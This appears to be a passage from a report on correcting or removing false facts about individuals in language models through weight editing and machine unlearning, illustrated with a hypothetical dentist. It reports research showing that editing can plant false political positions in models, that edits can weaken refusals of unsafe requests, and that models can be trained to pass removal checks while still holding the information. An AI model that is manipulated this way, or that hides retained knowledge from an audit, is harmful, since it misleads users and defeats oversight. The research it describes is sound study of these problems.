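Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the original numbers in one middle layer at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle layers retrieve what the model has learned about a subject when they process the end of its name.

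They treat part of such a layer as a table. The subject's name produces a list of numbers called a *key*, which the layer multiplies by a grid of weights to get a *value*, which carries what the model recalls about the subject. Unlike the rows of an ordinary table, the entries all share one grid, so changing the value for one key can change the values for others.

To edit Quill's licence status, ROME's software first needs her key. It puts her name after 50 short random snippets of text, records the numbers that reach the grid each time, and averages them. It then searches for a value that makes the model likely to complete "Marta Quill's dental licence is" with "valid". The search penalises values that alter how the model completes "Marta Quill is a", so that she remains a dentist. Finally, the software replaces the old grid W with a new one, W′:

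W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here k is the key and v is the new value, both written as columns of numbers. Wk is the value the layer currently gives for the key, so v − Wk is the change the engineer wants. The symbol ᵀ means transpose, which turns a column into a row. C is a square grid that summarises the keys ordinary text produces. The software calculates it by collecting keys from a sample of Wikipedia, multiplying each by its transpose and adding up the results. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and it steers the change away from directions that ordinary text uses heavily. The expression after the slash is a single number that scales the change so that W′k equals v. W′ disturbs the values of the sampled keys less than any other grid that returns v for this key.

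### An example with two numbers

A real key has thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the update behaves. Let W and C both be the identity, the grid that leaves every list of numbers unchanged. Let Quill's key k be (1, 0) and the new value v be (0, 1).

The layer now returns (1, 0) for her key, so the change we want is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). Since C is the identity, C⁻¹k is just (1, 0), and the number after the slash is 1. The formula adds a grid with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0) to W, which makes W′ the grid with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). Other queries pass through the same new grid:

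| Query | Value before | Value after | Share of the full change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), Quill's own key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) | 0.8 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |

The share depends on how much of the query lies along k. The output for the query (0.8, 0.6) changes by (−0.8, 0.8), which is 0.8 of the full change. The query (0, 1) is at right angles to k, so its output does not change.

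This is why an edit can reach paraphrases. "Does Marta Quill have a licence?" and "Can Marta Quill still practise?" both contain her name and produce keys close to k, so both receive most of the change. Unfortunately, so do questions that name the dentist in Leeds, who is also called Marta Quill. Models of this kind process text from left to right, so the words after a name cannot affect the key it produces. "Is Marta Quill of Galway licensed?" and "Is Marta Quill of Leeds licensed?" are identical as far as "Quill", where they produce the same key and receive the same change. The edited layer cannot tell the two women apart at that point, although later layers may still do so using the word "Leeds".

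An engineer could treat the phrase "Marta Quill of Galway" as the subject and take the key at "Galway". This would better protect the Leeds dentist, but a patient who typed only "Dr Quill" might get the old answer.

The example also suggests that the edit could damage other facts about Quill herself. A question about where she trained also produces her key, so the new value must carry everything else the layer contributes about her along with the new licence status. The search for v protects those other facts only indirectly, through the sentence "Marta Quill is a".

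Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 deliberately false statements, to measure spillover. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL, the model assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one in every case and in 96.4 percent of reworded prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, which the edit should not affect, the correct answer remained more probable 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent before the edit. This small drop was measured only on subjects that shared a property, such as another physicist when the edit concerned Pierre Curie, and not on people who shared a name.

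The Curie edit had a different side effect. After the researchers changed his field to medicine, the model wrote that he had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine, though nobody had inserted those claims. Meng and colleagues warn that even after a successful edit, a model will produce plausible new claims that have no basis. If an engineer restored Quill's licence in a model's weights, the model might also make up a tribunal that had cleared her.

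### Editing thousands of facts

ROME changes one fact at a time and in one direction. An edit attached to Quill's name may not change the answer to "Which Galway dentists have lost their licences?", because that question starts from the town. Meng and colleagues built ROME to study how models store facts, not for large-scale use.

Its successor, MEMIT, edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. The change is a compromise between giving the edited keys their new values and disturbing a large sample of other keys as little as possible. According to *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), MEMIT can handle about 100 times as many edits as other methods. It still needs separate edits for "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook".

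However, correction requests would arrive over time, and repeated editing causes cumulative damage. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes a test where MEMIT edited the GPT-J model one fact at a time. The model's answers about neighbouring facts got steadily worse as the edits accumulated. Some earlier edits also stopped working, though only about a third as many as with ROME.

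*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to prevent this damage by limiting what each edit can change. The method takes the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, finds the directions that these keys hardly use, known as the *null space*, and removes the part of each update that lies outside those directions. The remaining update has no effect on the protected keys, so in theory the model's stored answers for them cannot change.

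In the two-number example, suppose we want to completely protect the Leeds dentist's key, (0.8, 0.6). We can still make the full change at (1, 0), but the update must then move the unrelated query (0, 1) by 1.33 times as much in the opposite direction. If we also protect (0, 1), no direction is left and we cannot edit at all. A layer with thousands of dimensions has far more directions to spare, but still a limited number. If the two dentists have the same key, no projection can separate them. Facts about the Leeds dentist are also unlikely to be among the 100,000 protected ones, since few dentists appear in Wikipedia.

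*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated the original experiments and confirmed most of the results. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 99 percent of cases and in 93 percent of reworded prompts. MEMIT scored about 65 percent on both measures in Fang and colleagues' test. However, the score for facts that should have stayed the same fell from 89 to 69 percent. The guarantee covers only the protected sample, and it assumes that the method has correctly located the subject's key.

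Suresh and Hariharan then went on to 10,000 edits. Performance held up through 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000. Large-scale editing also made the models worse at general tests of reading and common sense and disrupted their refusals of unsafe requests. AlphaEdit's advantage was uneven on newer model families with different internal designs.

A large AI company would soon need more than 5,000 edits. If requests arrived as fast as disputes reach Equifax, it would receive 5,000 in under five hours. It could reject many of them, group the rest into batches and start again from zero edits with each new model, but it would still need a method that tolerates far more edits than this one.

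### Why earlier scores were too high

It is lenient to count an edit as successful when the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, because users see the model's written answer, not the probabilities. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested what edited models write. They collected 19,249 questions from three widely used question-answering datasets and edited in the correct answers to questions that a model had got wrong. This is closer to correcting an error than CounterFact, which replaces true statements with false ones.

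Six editing methods, each making a single edit to a fresh copy of Llama-2-7b-chat, succeeded 38.5 percent of the time on average, whereas earlier studies had reported around 96 percent. ROME reached 58.5 percent and MEMIT 55.2 percent, but two methods that keep edits outside the main weights did much worse and lowered the average.

Yang and colleagues traced the gap to how researchers had scored their edits. Many studies tested an edit with the same wording used to make it, and gave credit for partly correct answers. The two most misleading practices relied on information that no user has. One was *teacher forcing*, in which the testing software feeds the model the correct answer word by word and checks only whether it would have predicted each next word, so an early mistake doesn't affect later words. The other was to cut off the model's answer at the length of the correct one, which hid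 anything false after that point.

That hidden text matters to someone in Quill's position. A model could answer that Quill is licensed and add in the next sentence that a tribunal suspended her, and the older tests would count the edit as a success. One edited model correctly answered that April Fools' Day is on April 1st but added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". Others repeated the right answer over and over. When Yang and colleagues let Llama 3 8B stop by itself instead of cutting it off, ROME's success rate fell from 78 to 56 percent, with all other conditions the same.

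Yang and colleagues tested editing methods on three models, making 1,000 edits one after another. With ROME and MEMIT, each model answered at most 0.2 percent of the edited questions correctly. The best method, which retrains a single layer, averaged 40.5 percent but ruined most of the models' answers to unrelated questions. Yang and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit, so their results do not directly contradict those of Suresh and Hariharan. Gao and colleagues did test it, and scored written answers. The model edited with AlphaEdit recalled 96.5 percent of facts when asked directly but only 17.5 percent when it reasoned first.

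### What should follow from a corrected fact

If Quill has a licence, a clinic may hire her and her patients need not look for another dentist. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, called such consequences *ripple effects* and built a test for them, RippleEdits. One example gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The edited model should then name Prince as Carminowe's brother, list Carminowe's profession among the professions of Prince's siblings, and name Carminowe as a sibling of the founder of Prince's record label. It should give the same answers when asked about "Prince Roger Nelson", still list Tyka Nelson as a sibling, and give the same answer as before about Prince's mother.

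Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that the model reproduced when asked directly, and only questions it could have answered before the edit. Even so, average accuracy ranged from 38 to 66 percent. Edits carried over well to a person's other names but badly to logical consequences of the new fact. With ROME edits to GPT-J, accuracy on these consequences was 54 percent for randomly chosen subjects and under 6 percent for popular ones, perhaps because models hold more related facts about famous subjects that would also have to change. In at least 68 percent of the failures the researchers examined, the model gave a different wrong answer, produced unrelated text or said the answer was unknown, rather than reverting to its old answer.

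The models in that study are old, but newer ones have the same weakness. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested edits to Qwen3-8B with questions that needed the new fact as one step in a chain of reasoning. The model scored 25.0 percent before editing, 23.9 percent after editing with ROME and 23.5 percent after editing with AlphaEdit, so neither method helped. The paper's own method, which trains a second network to make edits, scored 47.9 percent. It scored 88.8 percent after the researchers added a sample of the same benchmark to that network's training data, but a company would not have such samples for every sort of question.

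Gao and colleagues got better results by abandoning small, precise edits. They had another AI system write a short background story about each new fact, and had the model generate questions that could be answered only by combining the fact with something it already knew. One copy of the model answered these questions with access to the story, and the researchers trained a second copy to give the same answers without it. The trained model correctly answered about 94 percent of questions that depended on the new fact, with or without step-by-step reasoning, and its answers about neighbouring facts stayed nearly as accurate.

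Results dropped sharply when the training used bare statements instead of stories. Some of the reasoning used for training described the new fact as something the user wanted the model to accept even though it conflicted with reality, so the model learned to treat the fact as an assumption for one question. Even with stories, implausible facts caused problems. In one case, the trained model recalled the false marriage it had learned, between Harry Kendall Thaw and Vishal Bhardwaj, but labelled it "fictional" while reasoning and returned to its earlier answer. A true correction should be easier to teach because it fits the other things a model has learned. But if the corpus contained several pages about Quill's supposed revocation, the model might return to that claim in the same way.

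This kind of training would require the company to write a story about Quill and train the model to use it in many contexts. That would probably put more information about her into the weights than was there before, which is a drawback for a private person that the experiments don't measure.

### Edits about real people

Much of the evidence on editing concerns capitals, buildings, employers and quiz questions. RippleEdits includes many family relationships, but mostly of people listed in a public database, and Gao and colleagues used invented people in their test. The most direct evidence about living people comes from Cao, Yin and colleagues' *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026). They collected 2,178 documented political positions of 261 American public figures and edited models to reverse them.

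The study examined how easily someone could use editing to spread lies, but its results also matter for corrections. Answers scored 0 if they did not state the new position, 1 if they stated it without consistent evidence, and 2 if they also gave supporting evidence. After edits with ROME, answers averaged 0.99 on Llama 3.1 8B and 1.30 on a Mistral model of similar size. One answer from the edited Mistral model stated that Kamala Harris supports an absolute right to gun ownership, then cited a bill to ban assault weapons and described her as its co-author.

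The new position was also fragile. On multiple-choice questions, the edited Llama model picked it 95 percent of the time, but only 33 percent of the time when it first had to analyse the evidence. The rate also fell when a user objected that the person's real position was well known. Similarly, a patient who tells a corrected model "But I read that she lost her licence" might bring the falsehood back. The comparison is imperfect, because Cao and colleagues were replacing truths with falsehoods and the objecting user was right.

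The damage to other facts about the same person is more worrying. A single ROME edit cut Llama's score on questions about the person's other political positions from 1.73 out of 2 to 0.08, and Mistral's from 1.42 to 0.07. Scores on other people's positions on the same issue fell less, from 1.74 to 0.75 on Llama and from 1.46 to 1.14 on Mistral. We would expect this from the two-number example, since every question about a person produces much the same key. An engineer who corrected Quill's licence status this way might well damage what the model has learned about her training, her clinic and her specialism.

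Cao and colleagues reduced the damage somewhat by asking the edited model for evidence that supported its new position, then editing that evidence in too. Answers became much more consistent, but much of the evidence was made up, including quotations from websites. The score for the person's other positions rose only to 0.29 on Llama. None of these studies corrected an error about a private individual. A model may contain so little about such a person that there is no stored statement to overwrite.

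### Keeping edits outside the weights

Some methods leave the original weights alone and store corrections beside them. GRACE adds a small table of keys and values to one layer. When the numbers passing through the layer are close enough to a stored key, GRACE substitutes the matching value, and otherwise the model runs as before. This solves some of the problems a person faces with ordinary weights, because the company can find the entry, show when it was added and delete it if it turns out to be wrong.

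GRACE also does little harm to other facts. In Yang and colleagues' test of 1,000 successive edits, it left answers to unrelated questions unchanged. But it does this by applying the correction only to inputs very close to the original. On Qwen3-8B, Chen and colleagues found that it recalled 99.9 percent of CounterFact edits in their original wording but only 2.3 percent when they were paraphrased, which was also the unedited model's score on paraphrases. Under Yang and colleagues' more realistic conditions, it got less than 2 percent of single edits right on each of the three models.

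A wider matching rule would catch more paraphrases but also more namesakes. A company could also skip the layer and put the true statement in the prompt whenever someone asks about Quill. Cohen and colleagues found that this method handled ripple effects better than any of the weight edits they tried, beating ROME by 29 points on one model. The method works only when the software recognises that a question concerns her.

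### When a model states the truth but does not use it

A clinic manager might ask an assistant to rank applicants without ever asking whether Quill is licensed, and the correction would then have to affect the ranking. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, studied whether a correct answer leads to a correct decision. They trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", then corrected the models with further training on the true versions rather than with model editing.

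A game with eight cards, each naming a city, tests the model's decisions. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" without seeing the whole board. A fixed rule then picks the card that best fits the answers, so any change in the choice must come from the model.

After correction, the models preferred the true capital in 96 to 100 percent of direct comparisons. But in the game, they led to the right card only 10.8 percent of the time, slightly less than the 12.5 percent expected from guessing. Models that received the same corrective training without ever having seen the false statements scored 88.4 percent.

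The game ended on the false capital in only 25 of 825 rounds, so the falsehood was not still hidden in the corrected models. Their yes-or-no answers had become almost useless, because they answered "true" about half the time whether or not that was right. The damage also depended on how the models had learned the falsehood. In the models above, false statements had replaced the true ones. When Tian and Rizoiu put false statements alongside true ones instead, the corrected models scored 82.7 percent. Quill's case is probably closer to this, because the web contains her correct register entry as well as the mistaken directory. The severe result comes from three runs on a single model. In tests on two other model families, corrective training impaired decisions even in models that had never learned the falsehood.

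The same study suggests that checking a correction by searching for the exact false statement can miss other versions of it. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on Facebook posts which claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The trained models mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, but only seven of those 15 gave the figure 183. A company that checked only whether its model still dated Quill's revocation to 2019 could miss that the model now dated it to 2021.

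Even a model that learned the correct fact in training may not use it. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin et al., 2026) tested eight models on 300 false claims about general knowledge. Each claim appeared once by itself and once inside a routine task, with some background, a required format and an instruction that discouraged extra comments. GPT-5.1 corrected 96 percent of the claims when they appeared by themselves and 10 percent inside a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 99 to 68 percent. Depending on the model, between 19 and 90 percent of the claims it corrected in the first test went uncorrected inside a task.

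Measurements inside an open-weight model suggested that it processed the false claim in almost the same way in both settings, and that the difference arose when it chose how to respond. The rates may overstate the problem in ordinary use, because the researchers tried up to ten versions of the task for each claim, newer models have replaced several of those tested, and the instructions told the models to stick to the job. But people do give assistants such instructions. If the manager writes "Draft a short rejection letter to Marta Quill, who lost her licence in 2019", a model with the correct fact in its weights may draft the letter without correcting the claim. A weight edit that only adds the fact can't prevent this, because the model already has it. Chen and colleagues instead adjusted one model's internal calculations as it wrote, and it then corrected 58 percent of the claims it had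 previously let pass.

### Whether companies edit weights on request

No large AI company is known to have promised to edit a model's weights when an individual reports an error. OpenAI's known remedies are blocklists and web searches. Anthropic and Google have promised to correct answers, but they could do so without changing the weights. A company might still edit weights without announcing it.

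The companies have practical reasons to prefer other remedies. They can quickly remove a filter that causes trouble, whereas an edit may damage other facts that nobody thinks to check. They would also have to repeat each edit for every new model they trained from the old corpus. But an edit has an advantage when other people download the model, because they get the correction with the weights, while a filter usually stays on the company's servers.

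If a regulator ordered OpenAI to fine-tune its model, as noyb wants for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the order would have to specify which questions the model must answer correctly, in what wordings, and whether it may reason before answering. Otherwise OpenAI could comply by fixing only the question in the complaint.

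## Removing a person from the weights: machine unlearning

In *machine unlearning*, a developer tries to remove information from a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, rather than replacing one fact with another as in model editing. In Marta Quill's case, the model would make no claim about a revoked licence. Grasshoff and colleagues surveyed research on people's rights over AI models and found that most of it concerned this kind of erasure, so anyone who wants to correct a model has to borrow methods designed for deletion.

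### Retraining without the data

*Exact unlearning* guarantees that the deleted data has no influence on the model. In its simplest form, the developer deletes the data from the corpus and retrains the model from scratch. If the only faulty page about Quill is the directory that merged her with her namesake, the retrained model cannot have learned the error from it. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, note that the energy for training a large language model can cost several million dollars, so no company will retrain one to correct an error about one dentist.

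A scheme called SISA reduces the amount of retraining needed. The developer splits the data in advance into, say, 100 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their outputs. To remove the directory page, the developer retrains only the model whose part contained it, which takes about a hundredth of the work. The saving shrinks if ten websites have copied the error, since up to ten models may then need retraining. Each model also learns from only a hundredth of the text, which is a serious handicap for a language model. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Measure, Don't Optimize* that such schemes do not scale to training large language models.

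*Approximate unlearning* trains the finished model a little further to weaken the influence of the unwanted data. It takes far less computation, but it offers no guarantee and may leave traces. Nearly all the methods researchers have tried on large language models are approximate.

### Why forgetting alone wrecks a model

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, write the usual objective as a sum of two parts:

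L = L_forget + α · L_retain

Training adjusts the weights to minimize L. L_retain is the ordinary training loss on a sample of data that the model should keep, and α sets how much this term counts. The ordinary loss is low when the model gives the correct text a high probability. L_forget works in the opposite direction on the data to be removed. In the simplest method, *gradient ascent*, it is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed. This equals log p, where p is the probability of the unwanted answer "revoked", so L_forget falls as p falls.

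This forget term ruins a model when used alone, because it has no minimum. Cutting the answer's probability from one in ten to one in ten thousand lowers log p by the same amount as cutting it from one in ten thousand to one in ten million. Training therefore keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the answer, and the model also uses those weights for every other fact. Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, report that when gradient ascent removed a tenth of the facts in a standard test, the model scored zero on everything it should have kept.

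Later methods give the forget term a minimum. One of them, SimNPO, has a formula that reduces to 2 log(1 + p) for a one-word answer under the simplest settings. The table compares the two, using natural logarithms:

| Probability of the unwanted answer | Gradient ascent: log p | SimNPO: 2 log(1 + p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.02 |
| 0.00001 | −11.51 | 0.00 |

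Once the probability falls to one in a hundred, SimNPO's objective can barely improve further, so the weights nearly stop changing. Under gradient ascent, most of the possible change is still to come. Adding the retain term also helps, but like AlphaEdit, it directly protects only the facts in its sample.

Other methods train the model to answer "I don't know" or disturb the internal numbers that a question about the person produces. Training a model to refuse can leave the information in place. Krishnan and colleagues trained small models on invented biographies and then taught them to refuse questions about some of the people. The models could still complete sentences from those biographies with at least 98 percent accuracy. If a company treated Quill's case this way, a patient who asked about her licence would get a refusal, but someone who asked the assistant to finish a sentence about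 her might still be told that it was revoked.

### Erasing the falsehood, then teaching the truth

Grasshoff and colleagues point out that a developer can use unlearning for rectification by erasing the false information and then training the model on the truth. For Quill, the company would first make the model unlikely to state the revocation, then train it on statements from the dental register. After some edits, the old claim resurfaced when a user objected, and erasing it first might prevent this. However, the main unlearning benchmarks test only whether a model forgets one set of facts and keeps another, so they provide little evidence about training on the correct information afterward.

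The closest evidence comes from methods that overwrite a fact with a falsehood. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, trained models on false biographies of famous people to displace the true ones. A real correction would replace false information with true information, but this work suggests how it could go wrong.

One problem was that the substitute texts could contradict each other. A typical set might place Stephen King's birth in Beijing in one passage and Tokyo in another, which pulls the weights in opposing directions. When the texts weren't checked for consistency, the model still scored 49 percent on questions about the people it should have forgotten. Replacing 90 percent of the texts with consistent ones made no difference, and the score fell to 38 percent only when all of them agreed. A company that teaches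 a model about Quill would need to check every training text against the others, including those about her namesake.

The substitutes also made the models less truthful about unrelated subjects. Llama 3 8B's score on a general test of hallucination fell from 71 percent before unlearning to 38 percent after the most damaging method. Training on true statements seems less likely to cause this harm, but Ye and colleagues did not test it.

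### When there is no record to remove

Exact unlearning cannot help if the model made up the revocation, because no page in the corpus contains it. Approximate unlearning can still target the false answer, because it needs only a question and an answer, not a source document. But the company must first confirm that the model reliably gives that answer.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, tested what happens when a removal request includes facts the model never learned. They trained a model on ten facts about each of 20 invented authors, then used gradient ascent to remove five of them per author. The removal request listed only those five facts in the first run, and added five unlearned facts per author in the second. The extra items barely improved the forgetting. The average probability of the answers to be removed fell from 0.995 to 0.31 in the first run and 0.29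 in the second. But the probability of correct answers about other authors, which should not have changed, fell to 0.66 in the first run and 0.41 in the second.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to which weights the update changes. If the model has learned a fact about a person, removing it mostly affects what the model holds about that person, but if there is nothing to remove, the update spreads to weights used for other people. Their experiment had no retain term to preserve the model's other knowledge, so a method with one would probably do less damage. Still, a company that tried to remove every hallucination people complained about might harm its model without erasing anything.

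Requests can also be too narrow. The five learned facts that the request left out became less probable only as much as facts about unrelated authors did, so forgetting did not spread to other facts about the same person. If Quill asked a company to remove the revocation without knowing that the model also describes a tribunal hearing, the description of the hearing would stay.

Kim and colleagues propose questioning the model to find out what information it holds about a person. Their software follows up on each answer and keeps only the statements that the model repeats consistently. A false statement counts if the model repeats it, whether or not it appeared in any training document. This method would keep a story about Quill that the model keeps giving and discard a year that it gave only once.

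Even then, removing one false answer may bring up another, such as a different year for the revocation. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget: Reinforcement Unlearning of Knowledge Associations*, note that when training suppresses an answer, its probability can move to related alternatives. Their method spreads the probability over many possible answers, to imitate how a model responds to questions about invented people. It also rewards refusals, which matter most for Quill because a model that is only unsure of the year can still guess one.

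### Tests on invented authors

Most evidence about unlearning people comes from two benchmarks. One is TOFU, published in 2024, which consists of 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, according to *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a project that compares unlearning methods. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 authors and then try to remove 1, 5 or 10 percent of them. Because these authors appear nowhere else, researchers can also train a comparison model without the removed authors to show what perfect forgetting would look like.

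TOFU has two main scores. *Model utility* combines nine measures of how well the model answers questions it should still be able to answer. *Forget quality* is based on how strongly the model favours right answers over wrong ones about the removed authors. A statistical test checks whether this pattern differs from the comparison model's, and researchers commonly count a p-value above 0.05 as successful forgetting.

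Hossain and Kagal used TOFU to test whether model editing can remove facts. They used ROME, which rewrites a value in one layer, to replace each answer about 20 authors with the word "dummy". Forget quality reached 0.121, while none of the four standard unlearning methods in the study came near 0.05. But model utility fell to 0.153, compared with 0.614 for the model that had never seen the authors. When the replacement was a plausible wrong answer instead of "dummy", ROME damaged the model so badly that it gave no output for many questions. Another method, IKE, did better, with a forget quality of 0.249 and a utility of 0.473, but it adds examples to the prompt and doesn't change the weights.

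Newer methods score higher on TOFU, but they have other faults. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) tested whether each of eleven methods removed the facts, kept other knowledge, hid the removal from outsiders and gave the company evidence that it had happened. No method did all four. Only one, a version of preference training called DPO, kept other knowledge well enough to pass, but it left signs of the removal that an outsider could detect.

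The best scores in that study come from an add-on by Tiwary and colleagues that can run on top of any unlearning method. It raised average scores for forgetting and for keeping other knowledge from about 0.75 to about 0.90. The original model drafts each answer, and the add-on rejects drafts containing content to which the unlearned model assigns a much lower probability. The weights that hold the unwanted information therefore stay in use, so the add-on suppresses that information without removing it.

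Removal is also harder to judge than TOFU makes it look. *OpenUnlearning* warns that the benchmark reuses its training questions in the evaluation, which may inflate scores. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that many methods greatly improved forget quality, but the resulting models still did not behave like a model that had never been trained on facts about the authors. TOFU also adds its facts through brief fine-tuning after the original training. *PULSE* (2025) cautions that facts from the original training, where an error about Quill would normally come from, may be much harder or easier to remove.

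### Tests on famous people

The other benchmark, RWKU, uses facts the model learned in its original training. It covers 200 real, famous people and supplies no training documents about them. This resembles the position of a company that may be unable to find every page about someone who complains. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) reports 13,131 questions about the people to be forgotten. More than half of these are designed to trick the model into revealing something, for example through role-play or a question in another language. Another 11,379 questions cover closely related facts that the model should keep.

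Ye and colleagues ran seven methods on RWKU. These are some of their results for Llama 3 8B, in percent:

| Method | Accuracy on the people to be forgotten | Accuracy on facts to be kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 92 |
| Gradient ascent | 47 | 79 |
| NPO, which has a bounded forget term | 35 | 73 |
| Training to refuse | 52 | 74 |
| AltPO, which trains in substitute answers | 28 | 53 |

Gradient ascent did not destroy the model here, presumably because the training stopped sooner. Even after the most thorough method, the model could still answer more than a quarter of the questions, and it lost about two fifths of the facts it was meant to keep. In October 2026, Xu and colleagues reported overall forgetting scores up to 30.5 percent better than those of the best earlier method, with similar retention of other knowledge.

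A low score on RWKU doesn't show what the model does instead of answering. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) trained models with four different rewards, and all four lowered the score. Some of the models talked about the person in general terms without revealing the facts, while others refused nearly every question. A refusal can itself look suspicious, as with the names ChatGPT would not write. Researchers also can't compare the result with perfect forgetting, because nobody has trained a copy of the model on a corpus that leaves out Stephen King. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) gives this as the reason it could not compute forget quality on RWKU.

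Neither benchmark includes an ordinary living person about whom a model has learned something false. The damage may also grow as requests accumulate. Grasshoff and colleagues cite research in which performance worsened exponentially as developers removed more data, and other work in which the harm was greater for some groups of people than for others.

### How forgotten facts come back

By 2024, researchers had repeatedly recovered information that was supposed to have been removed from models. Hossain and Kagal describe a study by Patil and colleagues that found deleted facts in a model's internal numbers and drew them out by rephrasing the question. Other teams recovered facts by training the model a little more. Zhang and colleagues then showed that compressing the model could also bring facts back.

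Developers compress models to run them on cheaper hardware. The usual method, *quantization*, rounds each weight to one of a few levels, and a 4-bit version has only 16. If the weights in a block range from −1 to 1, these levels are about 0.13 apart. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.35 to 0.38, both values would round to 0.33 and the change would disappear. Unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other knowledge make many such small changes. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found that 4-bit compression often undid them, while 8-bit compression, which has 256 levels, mostly left them in place.

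Work from 2026 has reduced the problem but not solved it. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested a method for making a model forget news articles and books. After 4-bit compression, the model's score on the forgotten news rose from 19.4 to 28.8, while its score on the forgotten books fell from 30.9 to 25.5. With *RepSelect* (2026), neither compression nor further training on harmless text raised the probability of the forgotten answers by more than 0.1 points, but those answers were about hazardous biology, not people.

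Further training is harder to guard against because the text doesn't have to mention the forgotten facts to bring them back. Earlier research found that training on text about characters from a novel could revive forgotten passages of the same novel. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) concludes that a shared topic matters less than similar sentence structure. If so, a company that removed the claim about Quill and later fine-tuned the model on sentences of the same form about other dentists might bring the claim back without anyone noticing.

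Some of the facts that return may be newly learned, since any model can learn from new text. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) therefore recommends giving the same training to a model that never saw the data. If the unlearned model recovers the facts consistently faster than this second model, it probably still held some trace of them.

Song and colleagues did this on a large scale, examining 398 publicly available models from which researchers had removed 20 TOFU authors with eight methods. They used software to prompt each model about a forgotten author without giving the name, then read the numbers in the model's middle layers to see whether the name was among the ten most strongly indicated words. They counted only cases where the model's answer didn't reveal the name. In 85 percent of the models, the name appeared more often than in a model that had never seen the authors. A typical unlearned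 model had moved less than a third of the way from the original model to that comparison model.

They then retrained a selection of the models on facts about some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. In models where a separate test indicated that the first round of unlearning was shallow, 70 to 80 percent of the other facts came back, compared with 0 to 2.5 percent where it indicated deep removal. Gradient difference and RMU appeared in both groups with different settings, so a person can't tell much from a method's name about whether her data will return.

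The reading of the middle layers gave a fair indication of which models would recover most, but not of which facts would return, so nobody could use it to assure Quill that the statement about her was gone for good.

### Who can check that something is gone

Quill cannot tell from a model's silence whether the claim is gone or only hidden. The company can find out more because it holds the model from before and after the change. Tiwary and colleagues suggest a score based on both:

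gap = average of (log p_before − log p_after)

The average is over the words, or fragments of words, in the unwanted answer. If each had a probability of 0.5 before unlearning and 0.001 afterwards, the gap would be log 500, or about 6.2. A large gap for Quill's revocation and small gaps for everyone else's facts would be evidence that the company had acted on her request.

Quill would still have to trust the company's figures, unless the company let an independent auditor run both models. The score also shows only that an answer has become improbable, and the information may still be in the model. Companies can also train a model to score well. Tiwary and colleagues do this, pushing the gap for the unwanted answers up to 6, which makes each word about 400 times less probable.

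When Song and colleagues trained a model to do well on their own test of the middle layers, its score improved from 0.67 to 0.55, where lower is better, but the share of facts that returned after further training rose from 28 to 39 percent. The training had hidden the information from the test. Their measure differs from Tiwary and colleagues' gap, but a regulator should still be wary of any score that the company has used as a training target.

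Another way to check is to plant *canaries*, random pieces of information that a developer inserts into the training data and later tries to extract. Grasshoff and colleagues point out that only someone who controls the training can do this. The method also measures a model's general tendency to leak data, whereas Quill needs to know about one statement.

### How removal can expose someone

Removing a person's information from a model can reveal who asked for the removal. Suppose a journalist has saved the answers last month's model gave about every dentist in Galway and asks this month's model the same questions. If only the answers about Quill have changed, the journalist can infer that Quill probably complained and can see from the old answers what the complaint was about. Someone with both sets of weights could compare the probabilities the two models assign to an answer, and so could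 detect a change even if the answer itself stayed the same.

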